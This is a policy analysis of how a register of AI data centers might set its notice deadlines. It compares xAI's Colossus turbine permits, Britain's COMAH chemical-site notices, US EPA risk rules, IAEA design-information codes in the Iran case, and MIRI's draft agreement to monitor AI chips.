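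The ruling on mobile sources seriously weakens xAI's defense, because the state's exemption required the turbines to be both mobile and temporary. The court has not yet decided whether xAI violated the act, what it would owe, or whether it must install pollution controls. It also appears not to have ruled on the NAACP's May request for an order stopping the turbines while the case continues.

The government is also still trying to block the suit. On October 23 it filed a complaint asking the judge to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP alongside SELC. In late November, its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, listed no development after the October 30 ruling.

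### The air permit would have been a late warning

A register that relied on air permit applications would have recorded both Colossus sites only after they crossed the yardstick of 10^20 op/s. The January 2025 application for Colossus 1 came 121 to 173 days after that site crossed the yardstick, counted at 8-bit precision. The table gives the same comparison for Colossus 2, which crossed between September 8 and October 19, 2025, at either precision.

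| Event at Southaven | Date | Lead time for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the site | Jul 16, 2025 | 54–95 days |
| xAI's email to the state | Jul 25, 2025 | 45–86 days |
| First turbines on site | Aug 1, 2025 | 38–79 days |
| Noise complaints | November 2025 | 13–83 days late |
| Permit application | Jan 14, 2026 | 87–128 days late |

The email would have been the best warning any official received from the Southaven project, but it went to an air regulator in Mississippi and concerned a data center in Tennessee. Nothing required the regulator to pass it on. For a register, air agencies could be asked to forward any inquiry about on-site power above some number of megawatts, even if they decide no permit is needed.

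The number of turbines would also have been a rough guide to the next phase. In mid-January 2026 the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, while Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2's computing equipment needed 239 megawatts. Cooling and spare units account for some of the gap, but xAI was probably also installing power ahead of chips, because the site's computing capacity had doubled by early April.

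### Temporary chips

Chips are much easier to move than 100-ton turbines, so an exemption for temporary equipment would be even harder to limit in a register of computing power. An owner could rent racks for 11 months at a time, replace them in rotation, and never have any that counted as permanent. The exemption would also be harder to justify. A generator that runs for a few months emits less than one that runs for years, but a few months may be enough to train a leading model.

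Lawmakers might still want to exempt equipment that a supplier brings in for a short test. They could add up the capacity of everything on the site on a given day, including rented and trailer-mounted equipment, and exempt only a small total. At Southaven, such a rule would have applied as soon as the combined capacity passed the limit, regardless of each turbine's age.

xAI does have a reasonable complaint about the process. It asked the regulator before it brought in the turbines, got an answer within four days and acted on it. A company that does this shouldn't face a heavy penalty because the official was wrong. The same thing will happen with a register, since owners will ask whether a leased hall or a half-filled building counts. If the authority published each answer when it gave it, other people could object within days. In Mississippi, the objection reached a judge nearly nine months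 after the regulator's letter, when there were already at least 27 turbines.

In Memphis, opponents never got a ruling because the permit was issued and the other turbines were removed. Late registration would do less damage than a late permit, because the authority would still get all the facts it wanted. But a late filing can't restore the lost advance notice, so the penalty for lateness should still apply after the operator files. Mississippi's air rules offer a model because, according to the complaint, a permit under them "does not release the permittee from liability" for building or operating illegally.

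The penalty would have to be large enough to influence a company's decisions. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year for one continuing violation. That is roughly 0.1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, based on Epoch AI's cost figure. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which a company might take more seriously.

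The argument over whether the turbines are mobile or stationary sources arises because air law regulates vehicles separately from plants. A register of chips would not need that distinction.

Outsiders would also find a register harder to enforce than the air rules. Neighbors heard the turbines, which stand outdoors, and a camera in a plane could count the running ones by their heat, but chips sit out of sight inside a building. The NAACP could sue over the turbines because its members breathe the exhaust, whereas few neighbors could show a comparable injury from an unregistered rack of chips. A register would therefore depend much more on its own inspectors and on records from chip sellers and utilities.

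## Chemical-hazard sites: one notice before building and another before operating

A tank of toxic gas, like a rack of chips, can sit behind a fence without the neighbors knowing, so chemical inspectors face a problem much like the one a chip registrar would. European law requires the operator to report the site early. Britain requires one notice before construction and another before operation.

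The rules come from the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical accident in 1976 prompted the first version. The directive sets two thresholds for each dangerous substance. Sites above the higher threshold are upper-tier and have more duties than lower-tier sites, which fall between the two. Britain implemented the directive through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), or COMAH. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, enforces COMAH jointly with the environment agencies at most sites.

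A COMAH notice is a form of registration, separate from any permission the site needs. According to NetRegs' *Who COMAH applies to*, an environmental guidance page for businesses, the operator may also need a hazardous substances consent from the local planning office. Upper-tier operators must also send a safety report, and the COMAH authority gives its conclusions before construction or operation begins.

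### What each notice contains and when it is due

The first notice lists the operator, the site's address and the person in charge. It identifies the dangerous substances "involved or likely to be present," with their quantity and physical form. It also describes the planned activities and the surroundings, including any neighboring sites that could cause an accident or make one worse.

The second notice, before operation, covers the same points, but the operator can leave out anything from the first notice that is still valid. Under the earlier 1999 rules, operators had to send a second notice only if details were missing or had changed, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents*, an industry summary. That saved paperwork, but an authority that received no second notice couldn't tell whether the plan was unchanged or the operator had forgotten to send one. A register for AI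 data centers could avoid this problem by having operators confirm in one line that nothing has changed.

After that, the operator must report certain changes in advance, including a significant increase or decrease in the notified quantity, a significant change in the substance or the process, and permanent closure.

British law requires notice "within a reasonable period of time" before building starts and again before operation starts. Regulators' guidance and other countries' rules are more specific about the timing.

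| Rules | Before construction | Before operation | Before a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Reasonable period before construction *or* operation | Same notice | In advance |
| Britain | Reasonable period (normally 3–6 months under the 1999 rules) | Usually 3–4 months | In advance |
| Ireland | At least 3 months before construction *or* operation | Same notice | In advance |
| United States | None | By the day the site passes the threshold | By that day for a substance newly above the threshold |

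HSE's *COMAH Notifications* gives the British period before operation, and *COMAH Document Submission and Review Timelines*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the Irish periods. The word "or" in the directive lets a government comply by requiring a single notice, so the two-notice system is Britain's choice.

The British notice periods suit slower construction than xAI's at Colossus 1, where site work began on April 24, 2024 and training started in July. Notice three months before operation would have been due around the time site work began. Notice three months before construction would have been due in late January, more than a month before xAI's first known talks with Memphis officials. If xAI had filed when those talks began, a fixed three-month rule would have kept it from starting work until early June, about six weeks later than it did. Requiring notice "a reasonable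 period" beforehand avoids that delay, but lets a company in a hurry argue that two weeks was reasonable.

### Sites that grow past the threshold

A site that starts below the threshold and later adds enough stock to cross it counts as a "new" establishment, even if it has operated for decades. HSE expects the operator to give notice three to four months before the site starts operating as a covered site. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* defined that start as the moment the larger stock first brought the site under the rules, whether or not the operator had built anything.

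Moving from the lower tier to the upper tier also makes a site "new," so a growing site has to report again at the second threshold. For acetylene, the two thresholds are 5 and 50 tonnes. If a register of AI data centers had a second threshold of 10^21 op/s (at 8-bit precision), ten times the first, Colossus 2 would have had to file a new notice before it passed that level in early 2026.

The rules allow more time when a site becomes covered through no action of its own. According to HSE's *FAQs by Regulation*, the operator has a year to notify if, for example, officials reclassify a substance as more dangerous. A register would need a similar provision if the authority clarified how to count computing speed. An owner of 70,000 H100s who had honestly counted at 16 bits would immediately be over the 10^20 yardstick if the authority settled on 8 bits. A year seems long for filling in a short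 form, though, and the chips might be gone by then.

Changing the unit of measurement can also force everyone to file again. When Europe changed its system for classifying chemicals, the old inventories no longer fit the rules, and every existing COMAH site had to send a new notice by June 1, 2016. A register should record the model and number of chips, which officials can convert into any unit later.

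### The most a site is likely to hold

Under an annex to the European Union's directive, coverage depends on the maximum quantity of a chemical "present or likely to be present at any one time." The directive therefore applies before the tanks are full if the operator expects to pass the threshold. A site's stock changes with each delivery, so a rule based only on current stock would cover some sites one week and not the next.

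Officials can estimate that maximum from the quantities the operator anticipates, the capacity of the tanks or what the permits allow, depending on national practice, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). These non-binding answers, which the group agreed with European Commission staff, also state that sites that exceed the threshold only briefly are not exempt. A site that briefly drops below it may prefer to keep complying to avoid sending its notices again.

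That last point would matter during a data center refit. When an owner removes the old racks, the site's installed capacity may fall below the threshold for some weeks until the new racks raise it much higher. If the site were removed from the register during that time, the owner would have to register it again, and the authority could mistake the upgrade for a closure.

For a campus built in phases, the European test would count the planned capacity of later phases if they are "likely." In July 2024, Crusoe could have argued that nothing at Abilene beyond the first 200 megawatts was likely yet. A register could treat a phase as likely once the owner has ordered chips or signed a power contract for it.

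### The American rule

In the United States, the EPA's Risk Management Program covers similar sites but requires no advance notice. The owner must comply as soon as a listed chemical is "first present above a threshold quantity in a process," under eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability*. The first risk management plan, which includes the site's emergency arrangements, is due by that date under eCFR's *§ 68.150 Submission*. The EPA (2020) held plans from about 12,000 facilities at the end of 2019.

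The program's closest parallel to a new phase is a second storage tank. EPA's *Compliance date for adding covered processes* says there is "no grace period" and owners must update the plan before the new process holds more than the threshold quantity. Preparing the plan presumably takes months, but EPA may not learn about the new tank until it is ready to fill.

The American test also doesn't count planned stock. The EPA's *Should tank capacity be considered when determining thresholds?* uses the maximum actual amount in a process at any one time, so a large tank that is nearly empty isn't counted at full capacity. An owner whose stock will exceed the threshold only occasionally doesn't have to comply until it does, and must then comply immediately. In an answer reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), the EPA suggests that such an owner file early or consider a "predictive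 filing."

On the four-hall campus, a rule worded this way would require registration in month 25 at 8-bit precision and month 28 at 16-bit, with no lead time in either case. If the authority treated each hall as a separate process, the campus would never have to register, because no single hall reaches 10^20 op/s.

An owner can report later changes to the EPA after making them. According to EPA's *When must RMPs be submitted, updated, and corrected?*, an owner has six months to update the risk management plan after a change that requires a new hazard analysis, and must otherwise update it every five years. Colossus 2 quadrupled in eight months, so most of that growth could happen within a six-month allowance.

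### Late notices and the cost of filing

The two-notice system has been in use for a long time, but neither HSE nor the European Commission appears to publish figures on late or missing notices, so it is hard to tell how well chemical operators comply with it.

A government may prohibit the use of all or part of a site if the operator has not sent its notice on time. The operator can appeal. Governments are required to impose a ban only when safety measures are seriously deficient. For paperwork failures, the Seveso Expert Group expects them to use a range of measures and reserve bans for "blatant disregard" of the duty.

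A similar power to ban operation would give an AI company a much stronger reason to register than the fines in the American bills. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt site contains about $26 billion of equipment, not counting buildings, land and utility works. If that equipment lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $14 million, over a hundred times the maximum daily fine for a Clean Air Act violation. The ban would still be compatible with registration as long as the authority had to lift it once the owner filed.

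The evidence on cost is also limited. An impact assessment by HSE (2015) estimated that the whole 2015 change would cost businesses a net £3.69 million a year in 2009 prices. That figure includes the new safety and public-information duties as well as notices, so the notices alone must have cost less. According to NetRegs, operators also pay for most of the authority's work on their site, including inspections. If companies had to pay for inspections under a register in the same way, they would have another reason to understate their plans.

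### The two notices applied to the four-hall campus

On the invented campus, the developer breaks ground in month 12, orders the chips in month 18 and opens the first hall in month 22. If each notice were due three months ahead, the developer would file the first in month 9, before building, and the second in month 19, before operating.

| Notice | Month | Lead time, 16-bit count | Lead time, 8-bit count | Content |
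|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 9 | 580 days | 490 days | Developer, address, four planned halls, 160,000 H100s in total, neighboring data centers |
| Before operation | 19 | 270 days | 180 days | Owner and user of the chips, model and number ordered, any corrections to the first notice |

The second notice comes a month after the chip order, when the owner can give exact numbers, and leaves three months for an inspector to visit the first hall. The first notice is much less certain, because it would come a month after the air permit application and add mainly a forecast of the chips. At Abilene, such a forecast was wrong by half.

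Someone also has to send the first notice when the chip owner is not yet known. The 1999 British rules placed the duty on whoever proposed to control the site's operation or, if nobody knew who that would be, on whoever had commissioned its design and construction. At Abilene that would probably have been Crusoe.

If the British rules were copied exactly, the authority would learn little about the other three halls. The 1999 rules tied the start of operation to the first installation on the site, and the 2015 rules require notice of an increase only above the quantity already notified. Since the first notice gave the total for all four halls, the owner could open the other three without sending another notice. The regulation doesn't require an opening date in either notice, so the owner wouldn't have to report a delay. The owner would have to report cancelling the fourth hall, because that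 would significantly reduce the notified quantity. This is better than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, under which the department couldn't have told a cancelled project from a delayed one.

Chemical inspectors can rely on so few notices partly because they also visit sites. They visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority schedules visits based on a systematic review of each site's hazards. A campus that opens a hall every three months changes too quickly for such infrequent visits. A register could instead require a short notice three months before each hall opens, in months 19, 22, 25 and 28 if the fourth hall opens in month 31. Each notice would confirm or correct the entry and give the next opening date.

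### Faster chips in the same hall

The comparison with chemicals fails when officials need to know a site's maximum capacity. They can work out the most a chemical site can store from the size of its tanks, but they can't work out a data hall's maximum computing speed from its power limit, because each generation of chips does more work per megawatt.

The next table shows what one of the four halls could hold over time. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 imply that 40,000 H100s need about 56 megawatts. The other rows use the chip-to-power ratios of Abilene's first building and the planned expansion next door.

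| Chips in the same 56 MW hall | H100-equivalents | op/s at 8-bit | op/s at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40,000 | 7.9 × 10^19 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| GB200 | about 69,000 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 6.8 × 10^19 |
| Rubin | about 122,000 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |

After two upgrades, a single hall that began below the yardstick would pass it at either precision without using more power. The combined computing capacity of all four halls would triple. A rule that covers only construction and first operation would miss all of this growth.

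The chemical rules partly cover this case, since an operator must report a significant change in the "nature" of a substance even if the tank stays the same. The Seveso Expert Group adds that swapping one substance for another with similar properties and the same classification might not need a new notice. Under a similar rule for chips, replacing failed H100s with Rubin chips would need a notice, but replacing them with other H100s would not.

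The size of a reportable change is harder to set. The group considers that a 10 percent increase may often be a reasonable test for a chemical site, but that a smaller increase can be significant where the stock is already very large. Existing size matters even more for data centers. Ten percent of Colossus 2's capacity in June 2026 was equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, or 2.2 × 10^20 op/s at 8-bit precision, more than twice the yardstick. A register could require a report when capacity grows by 10 percent or by a fixed amount of computing speed, whichever is smaller.

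An upgrade notice could be due when the owner orders the new chips. Epoch AI assumes that about one quarter passes between a chip's sale and its use, so this would give the authority roughly the three months' notice that HSE asks for. The authority could also record each hall's power limit and recalculate every year how much computing the newest chips could do within it. That figure would be comparable to a tank's capacity. The method would work only for sites already on the register, because a hall full of ordinary servers can draw just as much power.

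## Nuclear safeguards, and a draft AI agreement modelled on nuclear treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Under these checks, called safeguards, a government once had to describe a new plant about six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency later moved this deadline to when the government decides to build. The agency can't refuse the plant, so this is a form of registration, although the duty falls on governments instead of companies.

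In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, published a draft international agreement modelled partly on nuclear treaties. The draft borrows heavily from nuclear safeguards but leaves out their early trigger.

### From 180 days to the decision to build

Iran's safeguards agreement requires design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility." That wording sets no date, but Code 3.1 of a technical supplement called the Subsidiary Arrangements does.

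| Version of Code 3.1 | When the government must send design information |
|---|---|
| Original (1976) | Normally at least 180 days before the plant is due to receive nuclear material for the first time |
| Modified (1992) | As soon as it decides to build the plant or authorizes construction, whichever comes first, with fuller details as the project advances |

The usual explanation for the change is that inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie Endowment (2009) gives the more practical reason that 180 days didn't leave the agency enough time to plan and prepare its safeguards.

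A government that wants to hide a plant can ignore either version of the code. Under the original, though, a government caught building a secret enrichment plant could reply that its notice wasn't due yet. The modified code removes that excuse because notice is due once the government decides to build. An early trigger would give a register of AI data centers the same advantage. Inspectors who found an unlisted site under construction could establish a violation without proving how many chips the owner meant to install.

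### What inspectors gain, and how updates work

Early notice gives inspectors time to arrange monitoring before a plant is finished, and lets them check that its builders have not created hidden ways to remove material. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) makes this point in discussing Iran's refusal to let inspectors visit a half-built reactor at Arak.

Under the modified code, a government must also send more information during project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning, whereas Britain's chemical-site rules require only two scheduled notices. Nuclear inspectors can visit at any stage to compare the building with the drawings.

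Inspectors' right to visit a site doesn't depend on when notice of it is due. In April 2007 Iran argued that inspections of Arak weren't justified at such an early stage of construction, since it had returned to the original version of Code 3.1. The legal adviser answered that Code 3.1 only determines when a government sends information. The right to check that information comes from the safeguards agreement and applies whether or not the plant is finished or holds nuclear material. A law on AI data centers should probably also separate the right to inspect from the filing schedule. Otherwise an owner whose next filing isn't due could claim that inspectors have no right to enter the hall.

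### Iran's return to the original code

Iran agreed to the modified code in a letter of February 26, 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On March 29, 2007, it announced it was going back to the 180-day version.

The agency's position was that neither side could change or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, so the modified code still applied. Iran maintained that it was no longer bound by the modified code. The legal adviser agreed with the agency, but added that it was hard to call a return to the original code a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted that code for years as satisfying the agreement. At the time, more than 60 countries on simplified terms, and 27 treaty members with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, were not bound by anything like the modified code.

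Putting the trigger in a supplement let the agency move the date without renegotiating the underlying treaty, but the new date had weaker legal force than the old obligation. Lawmakers creating a register might face a similar choice between putting the trigger in the law and leaving it to an agency's rules.

Iran's planned power reactor at Darkhovin shows the practical effect. Iranian officials had announced the project publicly, and the agency asked for preliminary design information in December 2007. Iran sent it on September 22, 2009, but described this as cooperation, not a legal duty. The information still came more than a year before construction was due to start in 2011. Under the original code, Iran could have waited until about 2014, because it planned to commission the plant in 2015.

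### Fordow

The more serious case was an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, near Qom. Iran disclosed it in a letter of September 21, 2009, and later said the plant would start operating in 2011. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran dated the project to the second half of 2007, when it assigned the site to its atomic energy organization.

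The letter was either early or very late, depending on which code applied and when Iran decided to build. The table assumes that nuclear material would have arrived when operation began.

| Rule and date of decision | When notice was due | Iran's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | July 2010 at the earliest | At least 287 days early |
| Modified code, decision in the second half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 630–813 days late |
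| Modified code, decision in 2006 | 2006 | 995–1,359 days late |

The last row matters because Iran did not abandon the modified code until March 2007. If it decided on the plant in 2006, it broke the rule even by its own account of when the rule applied. Several governments told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006.

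The images don't settle the matter. Iran said it had originally prepared Fordow as one of several emergency centers, so the digging there might have had nothing to do with enrichment. The agency asked for the original engineering drawings and for access to the project manager and designers. When a decision triggers a rule, the party that made the decision holds much of the evidence of it.

Inspectors examined the plant on October 26 and 27, 35 days after Iran disclosed it by letter. They found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but none were there yet. They could therefore assess the plant's size before its most important equipment arrived, as an inspector might want to do with an empty data hall.

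Even then, the plant's future capacity was uncertain. Iran planned to install its basic centrifuge model but told inspectors that it could reconfigure the plant for more advanced ones. Data center owners can similarly switch to more advanced chips as they come out.

Iran's late notice of the plant reduced the agency's confidence that there were no other undeclared plants, and the agency asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any. A large omission from a register would likewise make officials trust its other entries less.

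### The dispute in 2026

In 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (United Nations, 2011). Iran did so under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again on February 23, 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, describes Iran as the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that isn't applying the code.

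The agency has therefore received no early design information on the reactors Iran has publicly announced since 2023. In November 2023 an Iranian vice-president said excavation for one of them would begin within days.

War has made it harder to separate the dispute over notice from the dispute over access. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. In February 2026 the agency offered to review the plant's design in an office in Tehran. By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors see the plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know the plant's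 exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

So 17 months after Iran declared the plant, inspectors could not have found it on a map. A data center's register entry should include its coordinates from the first notice, even if most other facts are provisional.

The agency's board has hardened its position. On June 10 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026). The resolution stressed that Iran has a legal duty to apply the modified code and can't suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. On September 9 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia opposed the resolution and can veto any action by the council, so the report may have little effect.

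Iran's main argument now is about security. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible." In November he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state media. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* reported that Iran told the agency talks on inspections could not resume under American threats of further attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) adds that Iran promised to resume its safeguards obligations fully when conditions allow.

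The security argument is strongest for the bombed sites. It explains less about 2021 to 2025, when Iran was already withholding early design information. Iran has also shown that it can cooperate at plants the 2025 strikes did not hit. In early June 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and examined updated design information for all three units.

### What the MIRI draft requires

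MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban the largest AI training runs and put most AI chips under international monitoring. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

The agreement would cover any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is roughly 1/6,300 of the 10^20 op/s yardstick at 16-bit precision. One rack of the GB200 chips used at Abilene has about eleven times the threshold capacity. The agreement would therefore cover a campus built in phases from its first rack, and nobody would need to work out which hall took it over the threshold.

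The draft also avoids the numerical precision problem that the Commerce Department left open. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, so an H100 scores almost the same at 16 bits (990 × 16 = 15,840) as at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The owner of 70,000 H100s would therefore get the same answer at either precision.

These are the draft's main duties and their deadlines:

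| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement takes effect | Find all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities | 120 days |
| The agreement takes effect | Submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types and numbers, serial numbers where available, and network connections | 120 days |
| After that | Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| A planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or abroad | Notify the technical body and wait for its approval | At least 14 days before |
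| A factory makes new chips | Monitoring of production, sale, transfer and installation | From fabrication until the chips are in a declared cluster |
| Chips break or become surplus | Keep counting them as working chips | Until the body certifies their destruction |
| A training run above 10^22 operations | Report the code, data and size, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve | Before the run starts |

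Governments would owe these duties to one another, so each would have to pass laws requiring companies to report to it first. The technical body could also refuse a transfer or a training run, which goes beyond registration. Emergency transfers would be an exception, with notice due as soon as practicable afterward.

The 120-day deadline looks too short for consolidating chips. MIRI's commentary concedes that this might require new buildings, and xAI needed 122 days for the first phase of Colossus in an existing building.

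### No rule for a data center under construction

The draft's first nine articles, which include all its rules on chips, don't require anyone to report a data center under construction. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of all fifteen articles mentions no such duty either. A hall without chips isn't a covered cluster. The draft defines "AI hardware" to include power supplies and cooling equipment, which can reach a site before the chips, but its declaration rules apply only to the chips.

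This is surprising because the draft cites the IAEA as a precedent. Its commentary mentions that the agency gives designers guidelines for making plants easier to inspect, yet the draft doesn't require anyone to submit designs. Its trigger is closer to the original Code 3.1, which depended on when nuclear material arrived, but with 14 days' notice instead of 180.

Two weeks could be too short for the draft's purposes. Inspectors would need to monitor chip use continuously at every declared site, possibly with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. This equipment would be easier to install before the racks are in place. The technical body could also object to a site's location, since the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A developer might learn of that objection after spending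 billions on the building. The body would then face the same pressure to approve that the EPA warned about in 1978.

MIRI could fix this without abandoning its approach. The technical body may propose changes to its inspection procedures, though American and Chinese representatives could veto them. The body could ask governments to report any building intended for a covered cluster once a government or company had committed to it.

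### Following the chips

The draft's approach comes from another part of nuclear safeguards, accounting for nuclear material. At Natanz, for example, the agency measured 10,412 kilograms of uranium gas going into the centrifuges between November 2008 and October 2009, and 814 kilograms of enriched product and 9,080 kilograms of leftover gas coming out. The 518-kilogram difference was consistent with gas still in the equipment, mostly in its cold traps.

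Chips should be easier to account for than gas because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and governments registered only 90,000, inspectors would know that 10,000 were unaccounted for. They could not get that figure from a system based on building permits.

AI chip manufacturing is also unusually concentrated. According to MIRI's commentary, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. China has its own emerging supply chain, so the system would have a serious gap without Chinese participation.

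A trigger based on chip delivery would solve several of the timing problems in the earlier cases. It would apply equally to a new campus and an old factory. Each phase would require its own notice because each needs its own chips, and so would an upgrade that replaced old chips with faster ones. A cancelled hall would receive no chips, so it would leave no false entry. The final count would also be right, unlike the 2024 forecast for Abilene.

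The drawback is a shorter lead time. The next table shows how the nuclear codes and the draft agreement would apply to the four-hall campus, assuming each hall's racks arrive one month before it opens.

| Rule | Month of first notice | Lead time, 16-bit count | Lead time, 8-bit count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Code 3.1 | 12 at the latest | At least 490 days | At least 400 days |
| Original Code 3.1 | 15 | 400 days | 300 days |
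| MIRI draft | Between 20 and 21 | 230 days | 140 days |

The last row makes the draft look better than it should, because the draft's first notice would cover only the racks for the first hall. The notice for the racks that took the campus over the yardstick would arrive about six weeks before the campus crossed it.

The real sites give similar results. At Colossus 1, two weeks' notice of the first rack would have come 44 to 96 days before the site crossed the yardstick at 8-bit precision, while notice based on the road work would have come 109 to 131 days before. At Abilene's first building, notice of the first rack would have given about seven to nine weeks' warning, and notice based on land clearing more than 13 months. For a slow project, even the Commerce Department's six-month look-ahead would have given more warning than two weeks' notice of the first rack.

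Monitoring sales would bring the notice forward to about three months before use, based on Epoch AI's assumption, but the technical body would often learn the quantity before the address.

Frequent deliveries would also create a lot of paperwork. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in one quarter, or about 20 racks a day. The draft doesn't specify whether one notice could cover a whole delivery schedule. If it couldn't, an official would have to approve shipments to this one campus every day.

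### Objections and replies

The 16-chip threshold may be the hardest part to enforce, and MIRI calls it challenging in its commentary. According to notes to another version of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and sites with fewer than 100 would likely be very difficult to find. MIRI chose a low threshold anyway because 16 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of the size the draft prohibits, and a larger unmonitored cluster could do it sooner.

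Staging the first declarations could make them more manageable. Governments could declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. According to the notes, this would give states more opportunity to hide smaller clusters. That risk seems acceptable for the first few weeks, since inspectors couldn't visit thousands of small sites at once anyway.

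Critics might also ask why anyone should track down old chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. MIRI replies that the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. This is a good answer for an agreement meant to prevent secret training runs. The objection is stronger for a domestic register meant only to show where most computing capacity is, and starting with new deliveries might be enough there.

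A government could also cheat on its own declarations. Fordow is a warning, because what the agency knew about the plant before its first visit came partly from satellite images and other governments. MIRI concedes that declarations alone may not provide enough assurance, and also relies on national intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Chip accounts would help with chips made after monitoring began, but they couldn't reveal old chips that a government had never declared.

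Iran's experience raises the further objection that a list of sites can serve as a list of targets. Iran justified Fordow partly as a backup in case someone attacked Natanz. The bombing campaign started a day after Iran declared the Isfahan plant. The declaration is unlikely to have caused it, since the campaign must have taken longer than a day to plan, but other governments may still notice the sequence. MIRI's draft gives them further reason to worry, because its commentary counts the greater ease of disabling consolidated chips as an advantage, and the agreement would allow limited cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

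MIRI answers that states might attack such facilities even without an agreement, and that inspections and a process for settling disputes would give them alternatives to attacking. The largest campuses would also be hard to hide, since they are already visible in commercial satellite images. Fear of exposure would matter more for smaller sites, and in a country that expected an attack, it could outweigh any penalty for failing to register.

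Governments could also use the monitoring powers to control their citizens. MIRI accepts that risk but considers it smaller than the concentration of power that would follow if a private company built superintelligence first. That reply depends on MIRI's view of the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would have little reason to accept international control over a $500,000 cluster, but might accept a national register with a much higher threshold.

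MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign the draft agreement. It proposes starting with smaller steps, the first of which includes each country tracking the AI hardware within its borders. A government could do this tracking alone by requiring chip sellers to report large deliveries and their addresses.
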